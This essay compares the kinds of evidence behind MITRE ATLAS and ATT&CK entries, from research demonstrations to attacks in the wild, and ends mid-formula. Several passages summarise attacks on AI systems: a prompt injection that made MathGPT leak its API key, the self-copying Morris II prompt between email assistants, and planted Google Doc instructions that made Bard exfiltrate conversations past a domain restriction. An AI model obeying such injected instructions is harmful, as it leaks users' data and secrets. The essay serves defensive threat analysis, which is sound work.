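# The evidence behind MITRE ATLAS case studies compared with ATT&CK's intrusion reports

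## What ATT&CK and ATLAS are, and what each counts as evidence

MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS are free public catalogues of how attackers behave. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains both. ATT&CK covers intrusions into company networks, cloud services, phones and industrial control systems. ATLAS covers attacks on systems that contain AI, such as malware detectors, face-recognition services, chatbots and, more recently, AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Security teams use both catalogues as a common vocabulary and a list of things to defend against. MITRE modelled the layout of ATLAS on ATT&CK, but the two differ in their evidence. ATT&CK relies mainly on published accounts of real intrusions, while ATLAS includes real attacks, tests and research demonstrations.

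ATT&CK, the older of the two, began in 2013, when MITRE researchers drew up a first version for an internal project. One team imitated known intruders on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network, and another tried to catch them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue's design paper, dates its publication to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE measured the project's success by how well the defenders detected "documented adversary behavior", so it needed a record of what real intruders had done. By the October 2026 release, the catalogue had 227 techniques for enterprise networks alone and records of 182 attacker groups across all domains, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

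ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with eleven other organizations. The partners renamed it ATLAS with version 2.0 in spring 2021, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The website opened that June with 13 case studies, and MITRE's release note (2021) lists 14 of the 16 tactics as imported from ATT&CK.

The matrix deliberately borrows from ATT&CK. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the post that announced it, explains that security analysts already used ATT&CK widely and should not have to learn a new framework. But a reader trained on ATT&CK may assume that an entry in the new matrix means someone has used that technique against a victim.

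### The shared format

MITRE arranges each catalogue as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's short-term goal, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. Each cell in the column is a technique, a way of reaching that goal. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific forms of the same behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the tactic as the "why" of an action and the technique as the "how".

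ATT&CK and ATLAS differ in how they record the evidence for each technique. ATT&CK's unit of evidence is the procedure, which is one particular use of a technique by a named group, program or operation, with its source. MITRE keeps separate records for groups (attackers), software (their tools and malware) and campaigns (bounded sets of intrusions), and links each record to the techniques involved. The source is typically an intrusion report, which is a published account of what an attacker did in a real victim's systems, usually written by a security company or a government. MITRE also accepts some techniques based on published offensive research.

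The unit of evidence in ATLAS is the case study, which describes one attack from beginning to end as a sequence of steps and maps each step to a tactic and a technique. MITRE classifies each case study as either an incident, which happened outside a test, or an exercise, which is an attack that researchers or a red team carried out. A red team is a group authorized to attack a system in order to test it.

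Both matrices have a column called Credential Access, the goal of stealing passwords and keys. The table compares one technique from that column in each matrix. The ATT&CK example comes from Strom and colleagues, and the ATLAS example comes from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website.

| | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Credential Access | Credential Access |
| Technique | OS Credential Dumping: copying login secrets out of an operating system | Unsecured Credentials: finding passwords or keys that lie unprotected |
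| Evidence beneath it | A procedure: the group APT28 uses Mimikatz, a password-extraction tool, on the memory of the Windows process that holds login secrets | Steps in case studies, among them MathGPT (an exercise) and ShadowRay (an incident) |
| Who acted | A hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence | In MathGPT, a named individual who reported the flaw; in ShadowRay, unknown attackers |

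MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions by sending them to GPT-3, a language model, and running the Python code it returned. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp told the application to ignore its own prompt and write code that would display the server's environment variables. The application ran the code and printed its secret GPT-3 API key. Stumpp told the developers, who replaced the key and began to filter some prompts. ShadowRay was a campaign against Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI workloads over many machines. Unknown attackers took over Ray clusters that their owners had left open to the internet, and investigators found cloud keys, payment tokens and OpenAI tokens accessible on those machines.

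Both stories serve as evidence for the same technique. The technique's name doesn't show which kind of evidence supports it, but since version 5.0.0 of the data, MITRE has also graded each technique by whether research, an exercise or a real incident supports it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines these grades.

A procedure in ATT&CK is short, often a sentence and a reference, and one technique can have a long list of them from different groups. An ATLAS case study covers only one case but is much more detailed, because it records the order of the steps and what each one made possible.

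### Five things that "real-world" can mean

Descriptions of both catalogues use the phrase "real-world" or something close to it. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as based on "real-world observations", by which they mainly mean reported intrusions. In its 2020 post, Microsoft called the new matrix "Grounded in real attacks on ML Systems", then explained that it and MITRE had vetted the entries as effective against production systems. An attack could meet that standard whether or not any criminal or spy had used it.

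People have continued to use "real-world" loosely. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) says real-world attacks "are happening" and cites an actual crime, a fraud that beat a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system and caused losses of over $77 million. *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), is more careful and describes a batch of new case studies as coming from real-world attacks or realistic red-team exercises. CyberDefenders' glossary page *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* does not make this distinction. It refers to "real-world case studies that adversaries use" and opens with Microsoft's red team attacking Microsoft's own model.

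It helps to separate five things. All the examples are from ATLAS.

1. A theoretical attack exists only as an argument. In 2020 an outside researcher found that anyone could register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, and see its production credentials. MITRE adds that a bad actor with access to the training data could make the deployed model misclassify faces at will. This is plausible, but the case study contains no sign that anyone tried.

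2. A laboratory result comes from a test system. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote Morris II, a prompt that copies itself from one AI email assistant to the next. They sent it to an assistant that stores incoming mail and consults the store when it drafts replies. The assistant leaked personal data and put the prompt into its own outgoing mail.

3. An authorized attack on a production system has the owner's consent. Microsoft's AI Red Team set out in 2020 to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The team combined ordinary intrusion steps, such as finding a valid account and removing data, with inputs designed to fool the model.

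4. A disclosed flaw is a weakness that outsiders prove on a product in public use and then make known, before anyone is known to have abused it. In November 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red showed that instructions planted in a shared Google Doc could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, send a user's conversation to an attacker. Google fixed the flaw.

5. A malicious attack has an unwilling victim. Security people say that it happened "in the wild". ShadowRay belongs here: researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had exploited Ray clusters for at least seven months, and that some machines were mining cryptocurrency for them.

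The scale is ordered by how close each kind of evidence comes to an attack on a real victim. It does not rank how dangerous an attack is or how well it was documented, since a red team's notes can be more complete than what investigators piece together after a break-in. The largest gap on the scale is just before malicious attacks. The evidence before that gap shows what researchers, testers and bug hunters could do, but it is not direct evidence of what attackers have chosen to do.

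The two ATLAS types, exercise and incident, don't match these distinctions. Morris II, the Azure operation and the Bard flaw are all exercises, although Morris II ran on a test system, the Azure operation had the owner's permission, and the Bard flaw was in a product that the public was using. ShadowRay and Clearview AI are both incidents, although the Clearview case is a disclosed flaw on the scale above, and MITRE names researchers at the security firm spiderSilk as the actor.

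A single case study can also contain different levels of evidence. In ShadowRay, the cryptocurrency miners were observed. Another step describes the attackers replacing a victim's AI models, but MITRE writes only that stolen tokens "could allow" it. A reader who wants to know what happened therefore has to grade each step separately, because the type of the whole case doesn't establish that every step took place.

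### "Was done" and "can be done"

An intrusion report is evidence that someone used a technique against a victim, and so also that the technique can work, at least under the conditions of that attack. A demonstration is evidence that a technique can work, but not that anyone has used it against a victim.

An intrusion report mostly adds information about what attackers choose to do. A real attacker wants something, has several ways to get it and risks being caught, so the use of a technique shows that it was worth the trouble at least once. Strom and colleagues give much the same reason for tying ATT&CK to incidents. They say it steers the catalogue away from theoretical techniques that defenders are unlikely to encounter because the techniques are too hard to use or gain attackers too little.

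Researchers and real attackers choose their methods for different reasons, and two ATLAS cases on face recognition suggest how much those choices can differ. MITRE's own red team defeated a commercial face-identification service with physical countermeasures, and its operation also used valid accounts and code sent through the service's programming interface. The fraudster who got past ID.me, a company that verified identities for California's unemployment office, wore the same wig in his selfie and in the photo on a forged driving licence. He collected at least $3.4 million. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but a defender who had only the first would have prepared for a more technical opponent than the fraudster.

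An advantage of demonstrations is that the person who ran the attack can explain exactly why it worked. In the Bard case, the injected instructions made the chatbot display an image whose web address contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the conversation out. Google restricted which sites Bard could load content from, but the researcher got around this by hosting the receiving script on Google's own Apps Script service, which has a Google address. An engineer can act on that account the same day, without waiting for a victim. Waiting would be a poor policy because a lack of published intrusions may only mean that nobody noticed them or wrote them up.

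How much the difference matters therefore depends on the decision at hand.

This difference in evidence matters most for deciding what to defend against first. MITRE's *ATT&CK 101*, an introductory post, suggests that analysts might start with the techniques that the most groups use. That advice makes sense only if the entries counted are attackers. Someone who ranked ATLAS techniques by number of case studies would partly be measuring what researchers found interesting to test.

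It also matters for adversary emulation, a test that copies the documented behaviour of a known attacker. Strom and colleagues distinguish this from red teaming, where the testers think like an attacker but work without intelligence about any particular one. MITRE has begun to build emulation material for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the initial scenarios include prompt injection (slipping instructions to a language model, as Stumpp did with MathGPT) against organizations' chatbots. This can be a good test of a chatbot, but because prompt injection is a class of attack rather than the behaviour of a known attacker, passing the test would not show that an organization can withstand a specific group.

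A research demonstration may supply enough detail to write a detection rule and check that it fires. It is harder to judge whether the rule's alerts deserve an analyst's attention, because that depends on how real attackers behave and how often legitimate users do the same thing. A demonstration provides no evidence of either unless the researchers measured it. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network, but administrators also run it routinely, so alerting on every use would be excessive and storing a log may be enough.

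The difference between a real attack and a researcher's demonstration matters least when repairing a known flaw. MathGPT's developers did not need an example of a criminal attack before replacing an exposed key, which is easy to do. The difference matters more when the fix would make a product much less useful, as barring an AI assistant from reading its user's email would. A company considering that restriction will reasonably ask whether anyone is attacking such assistants or whether researchers have only shown that it is possible.

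## How ATT&CK turns intrusion reports into entries

MITRE first used ATT&CK in experiments on its own network. In 2010 it set up a research environment called the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), where researchers looked for better ways to detect intruders already inside a network. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that the median organization took 146 days to discover a breach in 2015.

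In these experiments, which the researchers called cyber games, the attacking and defending teams worked on a live part of the network with about 250 machines. The researchers chose a live network because a detection method has to pick out an intruder from the large amount of harmless activity that ordinary work produces.

Both teams needed the same list of attacker behaviour, the red team as a playbook and the defenders to find behaviours they could not yet detect. Testing with invented techniques would not have shown whether the defenders could detect real intruders, which explains much of how MITRE treats evidence. The first version, from September 2013, mainly covered Windows networks, and MITRE published the list in May 2015.

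### The rules for evidence

In the design paper, Strom and colleagues call the main rule "empirical use". MITRE draws largely on public reports about suspected advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced groups, often working for a state, that try to stay inside a victim's network for a long time. MITRE aims to portray activity "happening or likely to happen in the wild", which also allows techniques that nobody has yet seen in an attack.

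MITRE accepts many kinds of source: threat intelligence reports, conference talks, webinars, blogs, social media posts, open-source code and samples of malware. Its analysts prefer an original source to someone else's retelling. They can use a personal blog if they consider it reliable, and they judge reliability by six questions:

1. Is the source consistent, both internally and with other information?
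2. Has it reported reliably in the past?
3. Do security analysts widely use, respect and cite it?
4. Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors?
5. Is the analysis sound? Do the writers give their evidence, their confidence and the gaps in what they know, or do they make leaps?
6. Do other sources corroborate it?

An analyst can answer all six questions without investigating the intrusion first-hand. Strom and colleagues don't say how to weigh the answers, and they don't require a second source. The questions about track record and reputation probably favour established security companies. The paper also doesn't describe any step where MITRE itself examines a victim's machines, so a mistake in a well-regarded report could enter the catalogue uncorrected.

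MITRE wants a public reference for each technique it lists under a group, so that users can trace the claim and judge the source. The 2020 revision of the paper also rules out using leaked or classified information, whether from companies or governments, as a basis for threat intelligence. The original 2018 version by Strom and colleagues does not contain that sentence.

Analysts must also avoid filling gaps in a report. Suppose a company reports that malware communicated with its controller over HTTP, the standard web protocol. HTTP traffic usually goes through port 80, one of the numbered channels for network connections, but attackers sometimes choose another port. An analyst should therefore not record port 80 unless the report specifies it. The one exception is that an analyst may infer a technique if the attack could not have happened any other way.

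MITRE is similarly cautious with sub-techniques. Analysts record a procedure under a sub-technique if the report has enough detail to identify one, and otherwise under the broader technique. A vague entry may therefore reflect a vague report rather than careless work at MITRE.

### Techniques with no known attacker

These rules mostly govern what MITRE writes about particular groups and their tools. MITRE has more freedom when it decides whether a technique belongs in the catalogue at all. Strom and colleagues list four categories of evidence for use:

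| Category | What MITRE knows about use | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | A public source describes use in the wild | Both the technique and its use |
| Reported, non-public | A private source describes use, while public sources show that the technique exists | The technique, but not its use |
| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but reports are missing or the evidence is circumstantial, sometimes because the source is sensitive | Its use only indirectly, if at all |
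| Unreported | No public or private source describes use | Published research on the technique, where there is any |

The "unreported" category can include new techniques that red teams have published but no attacker is known to have used. MITRE decides case by case, considering how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it. This policy is reasonable because attackers have adopted published techniques before, and MITRE says in its FAQ that new ones often come into use quickly. Public reports are also scarcer for Linux and Mac systems, so waiting for a documented victim could leave their defenders with little information.

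MITRE can add a technique to ATT&CK based on research alone, so a common claim about the catalogue is false. *What Is MITRE ATT&CK?*, by the networking company F5, describes it as a collection of behaviours that APT groups "have used at various stages in real-world cyberattacks". That description fits the procedures, which MITRE defines as observed use in the wild, but not every technique.

It is hard to know how many techniques came in this way. Strom and colleagues give no count for any category, and the fields they list for a technique's record do not include its category. An empty list of procedures on a technique's page does not prove that nobody has used the technique, because MITRE typically cites reports about unnamed attackers in the technique's description instead. ATLAS is clearer on this point because MITRE grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence behind it.

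MITRE also limits how much untested material a catalogue can contain and still carry the ATT&CK name. In the 2020 revision, Strom and colleagues discuss fields, such as building control systems, with little or no intelligence about attackers, either because nobody collects it or because no attackers are active there. A catalogue for such a field might have to include many behaviours that are theoretical or come from red teams. They consider this a valid use of the ATT&CK method but would not call the result an ATT&CK model. The paper does not discuss AI, and it came out seven months before MITRE and Microsoft released the matrix that became ATLAS, but its description would fit a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that relied on red teams well.

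### Why process injection has an entry and SQL injection does not

Evidence that real intruders use an attack is not enough to give it a separate entry in ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues give two examples.

In process injection, an attacker makes a harmless program that is already running load and run malicious code. The code is then harder to notice because it runs inside a program that belongs on the machine. Many groups do this, and many tools and pieces of malware have it built in. In most variants, a process the attacker controls requests access to another process, puts code into it and then forces it to run that code.

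Defenders also face a distinct problem. To detect process injection well, they need to monitor running programs and the interactions between them in real time. Related methods often leave a file on the disk or change a setting, which gives defenders other chances to notice. Blocking process injection is difficult because legitimate software uses the same functions. MITRE therefore made it a technique in its own right, with the variants as sub-techniques, under the tactics of privilege escalation and defense evasion. (That placement is now out of date, since MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in April 2026.)

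In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a badly secured website, and the database behind the site executes them. The flaw is very common in web applications, and attackers have used it to get into public web servers. Strom and colleagues still decided against a separate entry because they saw it as one way of exploiting a software flaw, with little variation in how attackers carry it out. The variants also call for the same defences. Analysts look for suspicious input in the web and database logs, and developers prevent much of the problem by writing the application properly. MITRE put SQL injection under Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique of attacking a weakness in an internet-facing system.

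The number of techniques in ATT&CK depends partly on how MITRE groups behaviour for defenders, so a common and well-documented attack may have no cell of its own in the matrix.

Choosing which tactic to list a technique under can involve judgement too. When MITRE's analysts consider a new behaviour, they ask whether the evidence supports the tactic. If they have no data, they also ask whether related techniques make that use plausible. So a technique might have good evidence for one tactic and appear under a second because the analysts thought it would work there.

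### From a power cut in Ukraine to 15 entries

In October 2022 a cyberattack on a Ukrainian electricity company caused a power cut. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated the attack and attributed it to Sandworm, a group that government indictments have linked to Russian military intelligence. Mandiant published its account, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), thirteen months after the attack. MITRE created its campaign record for the attack in March 2024.

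Mandiant first saw the attackers in June 2022, when the attackers put a web shell, a program for controlling a server through its web interface, on an internet-facing machine. About a month later they installed GOGETTER, software that created a hidden channel to their own server. They disguised it as a legitimate service and set it to start whenever the machine restarted. They also reached the machine hosting the company's SCADA system, which operators use to monitor and control substations, and may have had access to that system for up to three months.

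On 10 October the attackers attached a disc image, a file that a computer treats like a CD, to the SCADA server, which was set to run discs automatically. A script on the image started a second script, which apparently ran a tool from MicroSCADA, the control software, with a file of commands. The power went out as Russia began a series of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Two days later the attackers used CaddyWiper, a program that destroys data, on the company's office systems.

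MITRE's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2024) lists 15 techniques, ten from the Enterprise matrix and five from the industrial control systems (ICS) matrix. Each has a sentence on what Sandworm did and a citation to Mandiant's report. The table shows how five points from the report appear in the catalogue.

| Point in the attack | How Mandiant reported it | MITRE's entry |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers first got in | Unknown | None |
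| Web shell on an internet-facing server | Observed | Web Shell |
| Disc image that ran automatically | Stated as fact | Autorun Image |
| MicroSCADA tool running commands from a file called s1.txt | The file "likely" held the commands, but investigators could not recover it | System Binary Proxy Execution, stated as fact |
| Commands sent to substations | "Probably" commands to open circuit breakers | Command Message, stated as fact, with no mention of circuit breakers |

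The missing entry for initial access illustrates the rule against inference. Proska and colleagues note that the web shell was consistent with Sandworm's earlier habit of breaking in through internet-facing servers, but MITRE did not record that as the way in.

The last two rows are less satisfactory, because someone who reads only the ATT&CK entry will not learn that Mandiant never recovered the commands. MITRE's conclusion is still reasonable, since investigators recovered a fragment of the instruction that called the MicroSCADA tool, and the power did go out. Proska and colleagues are also somewhat less cautious in an appendix, where they write that Sandworm executed unauthorized commands. An ATT&CK procedure is a single sentence with no separate place for a level of confidence, so a word like "likely" is easily lost.

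MITRE's record appears to contain a small error that merges two separate actions. MITRE writes that Sandworm used CaddyWiper to wipe "files related to the OT capabilities", meaning the attackers' tools for the industrial equipment. Proska and colleagues report that the attackers used CaddyWiper on the office network, where it did not affect the SCADA server, and separately deleted traces of their work from the SCADA system. This could mislead a defender about how far the wiper spread, but anyone who follows the reference can find the discrepancy in a few minutes.

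The choice of techniques also depends on who does the mapping. Mandiant's appendix matches the attack to eight ICS techniques and MITRE lists five, but only three appear in both lists. Mandiant classed the disc image as Replication Through Removable Media, while MITRE chose Autorun Image. Mandiant listed data destruction under ICS, but MITRE put it under Enterprise, which better fits a wiper confined to office systems. MITRE left out Manipulation of Control, which Mandiant used for the effect on the power supply. Both lists describe the same events, so comparing attacks by their technique lists will partly reflect differences between analysts.

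### What a reader can check

A reader can follow a technique to the campaign, to Sandworm's record, and then to Mandiant's report. MITRE's machine-readable data also includes this link. In *Sandworm Team (G0034)*, the sentence about the disc image is tagged with the Mandiant source. The report includes technical details for specialists, such as network addresses and digital fingerprints of several of the attackers' files. A company can identify copies of these files by matching their fingerprints. Mandiant could not provide fingerprints for s1.txt or the disc image.

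Technique names can change. An older copy of MITRE's *Sandworm Team* page lists Unauthorized Command Message for this campaign, while the current record lists Unauthorized Message: Command Message. MITRE keeps earlier versions of the catalogue, which helps when comparing an old report with a new one. The campaign record lists techniques alphabetically within each matrix, so readers need Mandiant's report to find the order of events.

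The public evidence is limited to that report. SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, pointed out that Mandiant did not name the electricity company or give the size of the outage, so an outsider cannot easily look for the victim's own account. Mandiant first tracked the activity under a separate label, UNC3810, and later merged it with Sandworm, but Proska and colleagues do not explain why. They disclose that the Security Service of Ukraine worked with them and that the British government paid for the investigation. MITRE cites a second source for the campaign as a whole, but cites only Mandiant's report for the 15 procedures.

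This is still a strong record by the field's standards. The investigators worked on a real victim's systems, described the attack in detail and said what they could not find. On the six questions, the report does particularly well on the soundness of its analysis but offers little corroboration.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also used the entry in its *Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. Participants played the security experts of a similar company and worked through the attack, discussing which controls would have prevented or detected each technique. The center gives 15 techniques for the campaign but has participants review 20, and it doesn't explain the difference. One of its lessons is about how attackers exploit internet-facing systems in the early stages. The lesson is sensible, but Mandiant had not established that Sandworm got in that way.

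### The size of the catalogue

ATT&CK v20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has records of 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. The new campaigns include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE has since issued a minor revision, v20.1, but still lists v20 as the current version.

Most of this material concerns company networks and cloud services. The Enterprise part has 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. The ICS part has 14 groups, 25 pieces of software and 10 campaigns, and the Mobile part has 20 groups, 128 pieces of software and 3 campaigns. These figures add up to more than the totals because one record can belong to several parts, as the Ukrainian campaign does.

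ATT&CK lists 182 groups but only 61 campaigns, so much of the catalogue probably describes habits that analysts have pieced together from several reports, rather than single operations. The 971 pieces of software include both malware and legitimate programs, since Strom and colleagues also count ordinary tools that intruders misuse, such as PsExec, an administrator's tool for running commands on other machines, and Net, a utility that comes with Windows.

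Software records can also rest on malware samples, which MITRE accepts as a source. The records list the techniques that a program "implements", which an analyst can establish by taking the program apart. A procedure listed under a piece of malware may therefore mean that someone found the function in its code, without evidence that an intruder used it on a particular victim.

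## What published intrusion reports leave out

ATT&CK's procedures come from published reports, but Strom and colleagues write in the catalogue's design paper that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly." They give no figure, and their statement doesn't cover incidents that nobody discovered.

Companies don't choose at random which of the intrusions they investigate to publish, so ATT&CK may be skewed as well as incomplete. With a random sample, even a small one, its proportions would be roughly right. The selection starts well before anyone decides whether to publish.

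### From an attack to an entry

An attack can become a procedure in ATT&CK only after someone detects it, usually a company that writes reports. The company then has to decide to publish, and an analyst has to match the published account to techniques. Some attacks are lost at each stage. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, an appeal to companies to contribute their own records of attacks, lists five biases in public reporting and warns that counting techniques in reports "might give deceiving answers" about how common they are.

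Whether investigators detect a technique depends on what traces it leaves and how soon they arrive. During an attack, they can watch the intruder's commands, but months later they have only the logs and files that survive. MITRE compares this to the difference between responding to a fire in progress and sifting through the ashes. After the Ukrainian power cut, for example, Mandiant never recovered the file that probably held the attackers' commands.

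Even the traces that investigators find can be ambiguous. If a monitoring program records Mimikatz, the password-extraction tool, reading login secrets from memory, MITRE calls this a direct sighting of credential dumping. If a scanner only finds Mimikatz on a machine, or blocks it on the way in, someone probably meant to steal passwords, but nobody can say whether they succeeded. A company that only receives the file's digital fingerprint through a shared feed has even weaker evidence.

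Differences in visibility may explain some of the unevenness in ATT&CK. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) counted the techniques and procedures under each tactic in version 12 of the catalogue. The table shows five of the 14 tactics, with the number of procedures per technique in the last column.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Techniques and sub-techniques | Procedures | Procedures per technique |
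|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information to plan the attack | 43 | 80 | 1.9 |
| Resource Development | Obtains resources for the attack | 43 | 219 | 5.1 |
| Initial Access | Gets into the victim's systems | 12 | 263 | 21.9 |
| Command and Control | Communicates with the systems it has entered | 36 | 1,518 | 42.2 |
| Discovery | Learns about those systems from inside | 37 | 2,010 | 54.3 |

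Attackers probably do not explore networks so much more often than they plan attacks on them. Much of the planning happens outside the victim's network, where the victim has no sensors. Discovery happens on the victim's computers, and malware often has it built in, so analysts can also find it by taking a sample apart. Visibility probably explains only part of the difference, because MITRE did not bring the planning stages into the main matrix until 2020, which gave analysts less time to collect examples.

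Security vendors wrote 92% of the reports behind the technique examples for ATT&CK's groups, the press wrote 5% and governments wrote 3%, according to *Mapping to ATT&CK® from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020), a set of MITRE training slides. Five companies had published 66 (41%) of the 161 reports that Rahman and colleagues sampled at random, and Palo Alto Networks alone had published 22.

These companies mostly see what happens to their own customers, through the monitoring those customers have installed. Intrusions at organizations that can't afford such a service, or that hire investigators who don't publish, are unlikely to appear in ATT&CK. MITRE narrows the coverage further by concentrating on APT groups, although it also includes other advanced attackers, such as some that are after money.

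The number of groups there appear to be also depends on what each company can see. Two companies may follow partly overlapping activity under different names and disagree about which intrusions belong together. Strom and colleagues say that MITRE does its best to link the names. MITRE's introductory advice suggests ranking techniques by the number of groups that use them, but that number depends on which companies observed the intrusions and how they grouped them.

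Companies are more likely to publish reports about unusual intrusions. Pennington illustrates this with two invented groups, one that uses PowerShell, an ordinary Windows scripting tool, and a more unusual one that tampers with data in transit. He adds that marketing can influence which reports companies produce. The choice also depends on the victim, because some organizations attract more public interest and some are more willing to talk.

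Unpublished intrusions can still help get a technique into the matrix, since MITRE also considers private accounts. Strom and colleagues point out that companies can often describe a technique without revealing anything sensitive about the victim. But these accounts don't add to the procedures listed under the technique.

Finally, an analyst has to turn the report into techniques. An exercise in Pennington's slides uses a report by the security company Cybereason on an operation called Cobalt Kitty. The attackers sent phishing emails, some with links to a malicious site and others with Word documents containing malicious macros (small programs inside a document). The answer key has four entries for this part of the report, covering the link, the attachment, the macro's programming language and the user who clicks, but a less thorough analyst might have recorded only phishing.

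Pennington also shows how two analysts might map the same report. Both lists include Scheduled Task (using a system's own timer to run a program), but only one includes System Owner/User Discovery (finding out who uses the machine). The example is for teaching and doesn't measure how often analysts disagree. He advises analysts to compare their results and discuss the differences, since people tend to see the techniques they already know. MITRE and Mandiant's partly different lists for the Ukrainian attack suggest that experience doesn't remove the problem.

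### Studies that count techniques

Rahman and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to identify which techniques appear most often in reports. They started with the 1,070 sources that MITRE cited for procedures and kept the 920 reports that were in English, were still accessible online, described an attack step by step, and had been matched by MITRE to at least two techniques.

Several companies often write about the same attack, so the researchers also removed duplicates. They treated two reports as duplicates if both named the same group or piece of malware and appeared within two months of each other. They chose the two-month limit by reading 20 pairs of reports at each of several intervals. Of the pairs published up to a month apart, 95% described the same attack, compared with 85% of pairs one to two months apart and 15% of pairs two to three months apart.

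The researchers' merged dataset had 667 reports from 2008 to 2022, with 10,370 mentions of techniques. The median report covered 13 techniques. The researchers classed 19 techniques as prevalent, and these accounted for 37.3% of all mentions. They left out any technique in decline, even if it was frequent, and included moderately frequent ones that were on the rise. In these reports, the most common behaviour was gathering information about the victim's operating system and network, and the most common way in was spear-phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to the target.

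Of the 594 techniques, 142 (24%) appeared in none of the reports. Some may appear in reports that the researchers excluded, such as those in other languages, so this doesn't prove that all 142 lack evidence of use.

The rule for duplicates counts some attacks twice, because their reports appeared more than two months apart, and merges some separate attacks into one. If one report matches a second and the second matches a third, the rule counts all three as a single attack, even if the first and third appeared more than two months apart.

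Rahman and colleagues also treat each remaining report as one attack, which is a bigger problem. Of the 161 reports they sampled, they classed 87 as analyses of a group and 68 as analyses of malware. A group analysis may cover several years and many victims, and a malware analysis may not describe any particular victim. One mention of a technique could therefore represent a single intrusion or hundreds.

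The researchers treat frequency as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a technique, and they advise organizations to defend against the most prevalent ones first. MITRE warns about this step. The researchers' data support only the narrower claim that published reports describe these techniques most often. It may still be sensible to start with them, but mainly because good evidence shows that several attackers use them, and less because of their exact rank.

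Other public counts don't settle the ranking. *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, which the research company Cyentia produced with the security firm Tidal Cyber, combined statistics from 22 public sources, but a third of all techniques appeared in none of them. According to Cyentia (2023), the sources differ greatly in what they can see, what they measure and how they report it. Combining them can reduce the influence of any one company, but the result still can't include attacks that all 22 missed.

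MITRE responded by looking for data beyond published reports. In the *Sightings* appeal, it asked security companies and other organizations for records of techniques they had detected, and offered to keep the pilot data inside the ATT&CK team under a non-disclosure agreement. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Informing Defense with Adversary Sightings* reprints part of an announcement of the first results. Contributors, including the security company Red Canary and the electricity company FirstEnergy, supplied over six million sightings. After the project cleaned the data and restricted it to April 2019 to July 2021, it had 1.1 million observations of techniques, and 15 techniques made up 90% of them.

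This is far more concentrated than the 37.3% that Rahman and colleagues found for their 19 techniques. Some of the gap comes from how techniques are counted. If an intruder runs the same kind of command a thousand times, sensors may record a thousand events, while a report will normally mention the technique once. The novelty bias could also contribute, because routine behaviour is common in logs but less interesting to write about. The two figures don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

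Labels in event data can be unreliable too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed over a million events from a later 26-month period, with contributors including Fortinet, Verizon Business and JP Morgan Chase. Software had labelled most of the events and nobody had checked them by hand, so the center warns of a potentially significant number of false positives and false negatives. Human analysts can also label the same event differently. If an attacker uses a valid account to run a program through PowerShell, one analyst might choose PowerShell and another Valid Accounts. The center recommends recording both.

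Changes to ATT&CK complicate comparisons over time. Timestomp, the technique of changing a file's dates to hide tampering, was among the center's 15 most common techniques until MITRE merged it into a broader one called Indicator Removal. Sensor data are closer to the attacks than reports are, but they are harder to check because the contributions are anonymous. An outsider can't trace an event to its source the way a reader can trace Sandworm's procedures to Mandiant.

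Some security companies count malware instead. Picus Labs analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and mapped 15.5 million actions to ATT&CK, according to Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026). Picus found that Data Encrypted for Impact, the technique behind most ransomware, had declined by 38%, and concluded that attackers were moving from disruption to long-term, hidden access.

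Counting malware files doesn't measure how many intrusions occurred. One criminal group can produce thousands of slightly different copies of a program, while an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only the tools already on the machine adds nothing to the count. Counting families of malware reduces the first problem. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that did this for 951 families of Windows malware, partly by running them in a controlled environment. But a family that hit one victim then counts as much as one that hit ten thousand.

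### Why a count of reports is not a rate of attacks

The filters can be written as a simple product. Leaving duplicates aside, the number of reports in which analysts record a technique is

R = N × d × p × m

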